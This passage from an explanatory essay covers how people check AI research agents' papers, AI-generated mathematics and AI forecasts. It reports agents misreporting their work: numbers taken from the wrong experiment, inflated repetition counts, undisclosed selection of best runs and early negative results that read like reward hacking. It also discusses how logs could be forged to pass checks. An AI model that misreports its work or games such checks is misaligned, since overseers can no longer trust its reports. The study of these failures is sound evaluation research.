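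If a paper contains a number that the evidence does not support, the agent may have invented it or copied it from the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were claims about results, and the agent's files supported 158 of them. Of the other 53 claims, 47 used numbers that appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 used numbers that did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the files.

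Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly attach real results to the wrong experiment and seldom invent them. One paper, for instance, reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method, but the value comes from a run of the older method. Another reports an error of 0.045, which is the standard deviation from a different experiment.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. To test their methods, the researchers also searched for deliberately wrong numbers, each seven units off a reported number in the last decimal place, and found 88% of them in the files. If an agent had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, most would probably have turned up too. Some matches look like coincidences. One paper states that a method increases the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but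 the matching entry in the files records that a step took 1.57 seconds. The fidelity of 0.9992 is more convincing, since it is the right quantity for the wrong method. It remains uncertain how many of the 47 are real mix-ups.

The abundance of numbers also defeats the obvious automatic check, which is to search the files for each number in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the surrounding words as well:

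1. It collects the meaningful words near the number in the paper, including row and column headings if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every result in the files that rounds to this number, and collects the words in the result's label and file name.
3. It scores how well the two sets of words overlap.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten nearby wrong numbers. It certifies the original number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all the wrong ones.

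If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set of words around the result, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Suppose the sentence supplies six words and the label four, with three in common. That makes seven different words, so the score is $3/(\sqrt{7}\,\sqrt{6}) \approx 0.46$.

The program certified 85 of the 211 claims, and the human labellers had found support for 78 of these, or 92%. However, it certified only about a third of all supported claims, after adjustment for the sampling, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence that a claim is unsupported. In a separate test sample, 19 of the 31 claims it did not certify had proper support. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same excerpts as the labellers, recognised nearly all the supported claims but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the program accepted 7.

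### What the false reports show about intent

These papers contain a lot of misreporting, but neither study tested whether any of it was deception, either deliberate or favoured by training. A calculated attempt to fool the judge seems unlikely, because the agents knew the rules in advance and submitted the logs that contradicted their papers. An agent that considered the risk of being caught would have corrected the paper or falsified the log.

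One run by Claude Opus 4.8 shows how hard it is to infer intent from the records. A program's printed output listed one repetition for one method and ten for several others. About a hundred steps later, the agent wrote in its log of attempts that all the main methods had ten repetitions. This resembles a known lie under the test described earlier, in which a system has the right answer and then gives a wrong one. But the method with one repetition always produces the same result, so the agent had little to gain from the false statement.

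Training may still have encouraged such statements. If graders during training read the report and rarely open the logs, claiming ten repetitions earns at least as much reward as claiming nine, and the habit could persist where somebody does check the logs. The direction of the errors would provide some evidence. Careless mistakes should make the work look worse about as often as they make it look better. If both were equally likely, 16 or more out of 20 errors would make the work look better only 0.6% of the time. Claims of 400 training rounds instead of 320, and ten repetitions instead of nine, both overstate the work, but two examples are too few to show a pattern. Even a lopsided count could have an innocent explanation, since an agent that writes its paper from its plan will describe experiments that it planned but never ran.

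InnovationEval, Owen's (2026) test of AI research agents at the research organisation Epoch AI, comes closer to showing that agents knew what they were leaving out. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of it. When Owen removed the selection that went beyond what the task's rules allowed, little of the claimed improvement remained.

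Selection of this kind can make results appear to improve when the method has not. If ten runs of the same method vary randomly around the same average, following a normal distribution, the best of them will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above it. Every number in such a report can be real and come from the run that the report names, so a program that traces numbers to their source would not flag it. To detect the selection, the reader needs a record of all ten runs. Even an agent that knows it picked the best run might not intend to mislead, because it might not think the choice needs to be disclosed. That knowledge is still better evidence of deliberate deception than a wrong count of repetitions.

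In the Carnegie Mellon University study *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for selective reporting and three other faults in two open-source AI systems that carry out research and write it up. They found several of these faults, which were much easier to detect with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a more favourable view of the agents' honesty, though not of their research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked some of the original papers' authors to grade the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers received a 2 and a 1. But the researchers read the agents' records and code and found no case in which an agent had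 hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. The agents also supplied a script to reproduce every result.

In *Into the Unknown*, all fifteen of the same model's papers failed the integrity gate. The results differ partly because Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more attractive, so they might not have counted a paper that claimed 400 training rounds when only 320 were run. They also studied only two papers and ran the model in different software. The two findings are compatible if Claude Opus 4.8 often describes its work wrongly but seldom does so to make its conclusions more attractive.

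An agent can also finish with little work by reporting a negative result. One of the two agents had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Some of the study's collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early resembled *reward hacking*, getting a good score without doing the intended work. The medical foundation would face the same difficulty if it received a report concluding "we could not tell A from B".

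Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until they could describe the paper as "honest". One outside AI reviewer rated early drafts more favorably, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two questions produced similar failures.

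### Half an hour of grading

In *Into the Unknown*, the agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the 135 papers, or roughly 14 hours each. Grading them took about 63 hours, or roughly 28 minutes each. These are elapsed times and exclude the scientists' work on the questions, but grading is fast enough to apply to every paper.

Most of this half hour is spent comparing the paper with the task description and the agent's files. The files show much of what the agent did, but how much they show about nature depends on how good the experiments were. Suppose an agent simulates a plasma with a faulty equation and reports the logged output exactly. The paper's numbers would match the logs, but its conclusion would be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same point about their own program, which can confirm that a number comes from the stated experiment but not that the experiment was sound.

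Even as a check on the work, the comparison is only as reliable as the logs, which the agents submitted themselves. An agent could write an entropy of 0.8749 into a results file under a suitable label without computing it, and the program might well certify it. The vault's owner had the same problem when all the sensor readings passed through a computer that the system could alter. There is little sign that the nine agents faked their logs, since only two of the 135 papers presented typed-in results as computed ones. But if a developer rewarded passing this check during training, agents could earn the reward with far less work by faking a log entry than by running an experiment. Logs would be harder to forge if separate software recorded them where the agents could not alter them, just as the depository's records were harder for Madoff to forge.

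Judging the science itself takes longer, and the AI judge was less reliable at it. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to read three AI-written follow-ups to each of their papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' points about whether a paper had achieved the proposed goal. Its questions covered 75% of their points about scientific quality and impact, and it agreed with them on 64% of those. One scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the paper's engagement with earlier work as substantive.

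The experts whom Kirgis and colleagues recruited could judge more than that, because they had spent months on the same questions and knew things that the agents' papers did not contain. But reviews this deep took days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. Ordinary peer review is faster but much noisier. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. They point out that a developer can exploit this by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

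Carrying out a research idea tests it better than reading about it does, but it took about a hundred hours of skilled work in the study of language-processing ideas described earlier. Outside a few areas, such as mathematics with machine-checked proofs, nobody can check the conclusion nearly as quickly as they can check the logs.

### Whether stronger models report more honestly

Some people expect misreporting to disappear as models improve, because more capable agents make fewer mistakes to cover up. The results from *Into the Unknown* partly support this. The table combines them with the shares of numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program certified. "Research questions" are those about completeness and the scientist's bar.

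| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Research questions passed | Numbers certified by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 51.8% | 9% |
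| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 17% |

Agents that did better research also tended to report it more truthfully. The rank correlation between the third and fourth columns is 0.92, where 1 would mean that the agents rank in the same order in both. But progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 5 did worse on integrity than Claude Opus 4.8.

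Honest work also seems to be easier for the strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 1.3 hours per paper, compared with 19.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This fits the model in which faking becomes less attractive as honest work takes less effort and succeeds more often. Long runs do not appear to cause misreporting by themselves, because the link between running time and integrity disappears once Alfaqeeh and colleagues account for differences between agents and tasks.

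GPT-6 Astra graded every paper, including its own, so the ranking might reflect favouritism. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, and the two judges disagreed on 8. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the judge. But both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in those by Anthropic's and the most in those by the open-weight agents. The word-comparison program, which uses no AI model, also certified far more of the numbers from OpenAI's two agents. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the whole ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was especially lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though with so few papers this could be chance.

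Claude Opus 5.5's results as an agent fit less well with steady improvement. It passed 90% of the integrity questions, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers, about as few as for the weakest agents. Only two or three of the judge's questions per paper check whether numbers match the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly while many of the others were hard to trace. They treat this as a hypothesis, because confirming it would require hand-labelling a sample of numbers from the agent's papers. If it is right, the agent's reports were reliable where the judge checked but much less so elsewhere, and a judge that checked only headline numbers would overrate the agent.

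The agents also knew what the judge would look for. A model that is better at following instructions would score higher on disclosed rules even if it were no more honest in general. Researchers could separate honesty from instruction-following by leaving some integrity rules out of the task description and comparing how often agents break the disclosed and undisclosed rules. The software around the models also differed, and some Claude agents were much more likely than others to have an automatic completeness check fail to run, so software differences may explain part of the ranking.

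Even a real fall in misreporting could hide a change in its causes. Suppose an older agent gets 35 out of 100 statements about its work wrong through carelessness. A newer agent gets 2 wrong through carelessness and another 3 because they make the paper more convincing. The total has fallen from 35 to 5, but only the newer agent is deceptive. The integrity gate would show only the improvement. To notice the change, graders would have to find the three deceptive statements in a mostly accurate paper and record which errors made the paper more convincing.

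## AI mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

A computer can check a mathematical conclusion if somebody writes out the whole proof in a formal language. In 2026 the AI company OpenAI published AI-generated mathematics both with and without this check, so we can compare how quickly people learned whether the mathematics was correct in each case.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI put online 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI writes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

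Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 results would have a Lean proof and 216 would not. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

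### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the simple theorem that if $x \ge -1$, then $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$.

They also give a faulty proof of it. The proof rewrites the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that neither factor is ever negative. The factorization is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, since $x - 1$ is negative whenever $x$ is below 1. But the theorem is true, so a hurried reader might well accept the argument.

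A Lean proof of the theorem involves four steps:

1. Someone writes the statement formally: for every real number $x$, if $-1 \le x$, then $0 \le x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$.
2. The proof gives a reason for each inference. The polynomial equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, a square is never negative, $x + 1$ is not negative by assumption, and so the product isn't negative either.
3. A small program called the *kernel* checks each inference. If the proof uses an earlier theorem, such as the one about squares, the kernel has checked that theorem too. The chain ends at definitions and three standard axioms, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains.
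4. Someone confirms that the proof adds no axioms of its own and does not contain the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. An additional axiom could simply assert the conclusion.

The faulty factorisation would fail at the third step, however well the surrounding text was written. The kernel could contain a mistake, but other people can run the same proof through an independently written checker. The organisation behind Lean lists a public benchmark of such checkers.

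### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factorisation. This confirmed the theorem, but the original written proof was still wrong.

They trace this to the translation process, in which the AI system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the formal statement. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

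The same gap appears in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that breakdown can happen, with a written paper and a Lean version. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

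Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and found places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function $F$ on a two-dimensional surface. The lemma limits how large the first $m$ derivatives of a related function, $N^{-1}F$, can be. The written argument treats $F$ as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$:

- If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency $k$ shrinks at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$.
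- Passing from $F$ to $N^{-1}F$ multiplies each wave by at most a constant times $|k|$.
- Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to $|k|^m$.

This leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about $r$ is proportional to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = r^{-2}$, which is finite. Four additional derivatives are therefore enough. The closest Lean theorem assumes five, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma.

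At another point, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, whereas the Lean version needs a second quantity and proves its bound differently. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes, though the prompts specified which lemma or bound to examine. Bastounis and colleagues call the manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming". They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

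Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore these mismatches, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another proof can't, because Lean has not checked the lemma as written. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

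### What the formal statement leaves to people

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. The statement that $a - b$ is never negative is therefore trivially true in Lean, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would think it false. A system that writes both the statement and the proof could also choose an easier statement, such as the earlier theorem restricted to $x \ge 1$.

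As a precaution, the programmer gasstationmanager (2026) recommends in *Updates* keeping a separate folder that contains only the theorem statements. Other software then checks that the finished proofs match these statements. A person still has to read the statements and the definitions they use, but these are usually much shorter than the proofs.

The Navier–Stokes result shows why the exact statement matters. The Clay Institute's prize problem has four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would solve it. Under A and B, a flow that starts smooth stays smooth if no external force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no smooth solution lasts forever. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. That theorem doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an external force,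 though a reader might assume otherwise from a headline saying that AI has solved the problem. It also doesn't predict infinite speeds in real water, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules.

Mathematicians also want to learn from a proof. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

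Lean also cannot show where the ideas in a proof came from. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

### How long the truth took

The first errors in the October release emerged quickly. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised fourteen more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

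Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

| What was in question | How people checked it | When an answer came |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes theorem | Lean | Within 17 hours of the agents' proof, before publication |
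| The Navier–Stokes proof | Mathematicians' judgement | By 22 September, two weeks after publication, those NPR contacted believed it technically correct |
| Three October manuscripts | Review of the written proofs | One day after publication |
| Most other results without a Lean proof | Expert review | Usually months or years for major results |

The mathematicians' confidence after two weeks may rest partly on the Lean proof, so the second row does not reliably measure unaided review. The one-day delay in the third row is misleadingly short because it covers only errors that people have already found. The estimate in the last row comes from International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

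Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He warned that mathematicians would need time to accept the results.

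The withdrawn manuscripts contained an error, but nothing in these accounts shows that the model or OpenAI deceived anyone. OpenAI had warned that such errors were possible, and it attached a note to each withdrawn manuscript explaining the gap.

An AI-written proof can convince people and still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one that had first seemed correct turned out to be incorrect. Ten problems are too few to estimate how often this happens.

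Even a low rate of false proofs could matter when a developer tries thousands of problems and publishes the successes. Suppose each of the 372 families answers one problem, and that the model correctly solved 335 of the 4,000 and wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of the rest. About 37 of the published results, or one in ten, would then be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would help others judge how selective the release was.

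Asking another AI model does not establish whether a result is correct. The *Information Age* article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". Without a Lean proof, a reader cannot easily tell which of the two models is wrong. Models may also share a mistake. In Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, an essay from August 2025, a mathematics professor recalls that several models all made the same subtle mistake when asked about a topic at the edge of current research. This is one person's experience with models that are now old.

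OpenAI had already shown that it could limit a release to checked results. On 1 August it published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks the company should have done the same in October by first announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Mathematicians were left to do most of the checking of the others. If a specialist needed two weeks to review each of the 216 main results without a Lean proof, reviewing them all would take one person more than eight years.

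### How much of science and planning Lean could check

Lean removes most of the advantage of a false but convincing proof, because it rejects a false proof of the agreed statement within hours. A developer can use the result during training to reward a model for proofs that Lean accepts and not for persuasive prose. But if the same model also writes the formal statement, training could favour statements that are easy to prove and sound more impressive than they are. The OpenAI releases provide no evidence that this has happened.

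Machine-checked proof suits mathematics and the parts of computer science in which people can prove that a program meets a written specification. In other sciences, it can check the derivation from assumptions to a prediction, but not whether the assumptions describe the world. The AI-written papers on plasma physics and materials science need experiments or simulations, which a proof cannot replace.

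The medical foundation could use Lean for a small part of its decision. Suppose a report gives approach A a 30% chance of producing a treatment worth 100, and approach B a 20% chance of producing one worth 120. A's expected value is then 30 and B's is 24. Lean can confirm this arithmetic, and that A stays ahead as long as B's chance is below 25%, but it can't confirm that A's chance is 30%. If the evidence supported only 20% for A, its expected value would be 20 and B would be the better choice. A system whose training had rewarded it for persuading the board could therefore mislead the board by overstating A's chance of success, even if its proof was valid.

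## Forecasts and strategic advice that take years to judge

The board cannot use Lean to check whether approach A really has a 30% chance of producing a treatment, but it could check how the system's earlier estimates turned out. That requires waiting for results. The board can wait to see whether A produces a treatment, but if it rejects approach B, there will be no result to check.

Even A's outcome will reveal little about whether 30% was the right estimate. If the evidence supported only 20%, the chance of failure was 80% rather than 70%, so seeing A fail would hardly help the board decide between the two estimates. A single forecast is almost impossible to grade, so a forecaster can be graded only over many forecasts.

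### How slowly a track record builds up

Suppose the board wants to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time, which is no better than a coin. It accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a coin for a good adviser, and it wants an 80% chance of recognising a good one. If a good adviser is right with probability $a$, the number of decisions the board has to observe is about

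$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.25} + 0.842\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The numerator measures how much luck can move the score, and the denominator is the difference in skill.

| How often the adviser is right | Decisions needed | Years at four decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 154 |
| 60% | 153 | 38 |
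| 70% | 37 | 9 |

If each outcome takes five years to arrive, the board has to add five years to the last column.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. An adviser who believes that interest rates will stay low may be right or wrong about a dozen investments at once. The formula for correlated judges, from the section on the vault, applies here. If every pair of decisions had a correlation of only 0.05, any number of decisions would count as at most 20 independent ones, so the board could never reach 153.

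Probabilities carry more information than verdicts of right or wrong, which helps a little. In the newsletter post *the forecasting proficiency test*, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, estimates that telling consistent accuracy from luck takes about 100 different questions. The project needed nine months to collect that many.

An AI system can build a track record faster than a human adviser on questions that resolve within weeks, because it can answer thousands of them in a day. But its record on twenty-year questions grows no faster than a person's, since both must wait for the outcomes.

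### What people have managed over decades

Luke Muehlhauser searched the record of human forecasts for evidence that anyone can forecast so far ahead. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in much the same position as the medical foundation, and reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he found it hard to learn much of value from past forecasts of ten years or more.

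Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying what would count as reliable. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline, such as extending a trend, for judging how hard the questions had been. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most high-profile studies went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Vagueness also protects forecasters, because no later event can prove a vague forecast wrong. An AI adviser rewarded for avoiding visible mistakes could learn to be vague without intending to mislead.

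Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provided better evidence a few years later in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They graded 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated which borders would change. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

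The main measure was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On average, forecasters get their best score by reporting the probability they believe.

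| Questions | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base rate for every country | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The fourth column shows the score for giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries where the event happened, which nobody could have known beforehand. Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat that score at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Specialists in border disputes were no better than the other forecasters.

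These results make it hard to argue that long-range forecasting is impossible, but they rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate observations, which probably overstates the evidence. The specialists still led when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb. The researchers had chosen slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance, and they concede that the period was placid. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that most of the questions were probably easier than those in other tournaments.

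The forecasts of nuclear war show how little we can learn from one course of history. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of 25 years passing without an attack.

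### From short questions to long ones

AI forecasters have improved quickly on questions that resolve soon. In a 2023 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median of the human crowd, and no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has since tracked the gap between AI and human forecasters on events that have not happened yet. In October 2025, the institute reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

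If they do draw level, a foundation would have good reason to use an AI system for questions like those in the benchmark. How far this supports a twenty-year forecast depends on how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, and Tetlock and colleagues found that this varies by subject. With each additional year, error grew about two and a half times as fast on questions about borders as on questions about nuclear weapons. Short-range results alone would not have shown these rates, although the specialists' lead at five years on nuclear questions was a hint.

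The questions also differ in kind from the board's. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ForecastBench paper's breakdown of 6,402 questions. About half came from one database of armed conflicts, and most of those asked whether the numbers would rise. Forecasters can extrapolate from recent data on such questions, but they have hardly any data on a new research approach.

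An AI system may also match people by copying them. Many benchmark questions come from public prediction markets, where a system can look up the crowd's current estimate. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. No such crowd exists for A against B, so a system that relied on finding and repeating other people's forecasts would have none to repeat.

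Choosing the forecaster with the best score can also reward overconfidence. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds, and lower scores are better. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores either 0 or 1, and 0.5 on average. If the contest attracts gamblers on both sides, one of them always wins with a perfect score, even though gamblers are worse forecasters.

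Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted shaping the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. They think it is unclear whether current language models do the same, because the models' answers are not consistent enough. But a developer who trains many versions and keeps the top scorer could select an overconfident one without anyone intending it. Testing each version over several separate periods would reduce the risk, since an overconfident version is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

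### Testing a forecaster on the past

To avoid waiting even a few months for results, developers often use a *backtest*. They ask a model to forecast events after some past date, using only information from before that date, and grade the answers immediately because the outcomes are already known.

It is difficult to keep the outcomes from the model. Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that it is being graded in 2025, because a yes could not be confirmed before 2026. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions were included only because the event happened early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

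Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Some of the pages were misdated, and others were old but ranked highly because of what happened later.

The model may also have read about the outcome during training. Testers usually check for this by comparing its scores on events before and after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect it remembered the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a version of this test on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the answers, but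 four of the five still failed the test because they did significantly better on the older questions.

A model knows more about the world around its training cutoff than about the world a year later. This legitimate advantage produces the same pattern as memorised answers, and Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone cannot separate the two. The test can wrongly flag a model that has not memorised answers, and a model that passes may still have memorised them.

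A trace of memory is enough to distort the score. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 40%, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 70% and the score falls to 0.09. Half the memory has removed three quarters of the error. In general, a pull of strength $w$ removes a share

$$1 - (1-w)^2 = w(2-w)$$

of the honest error. The benefit is greatest on outcomes that surprised people, which are the ones that best reveal forecasting skill.

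Zhang and Stadie offer two remedies. A tester can compare questions that resolved just before the cutoff with those that resolved just after. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually across that date, whereas memorised answers stop abruptly. The tester can also compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen any of the answers. Using these methods on frontier models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested boundaries in five models that had looked suspicious on the simpler test. Careful backtests over short periods may therefore be quite trustworthy.

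Backtests are much less useful to the foundation. A clean backtest of a twenty-year forecast needs a system that knows nothing after 2006. A developer could in principle train one on old texts, but it would be too outdated to stand in for the system that advises the board. Nothing in either paper suggests that a model deliberately passed off a memory as a forecast. A model that has absorbed the outcome may simply rate that outcome as likely.

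### Checking forecasts against each other

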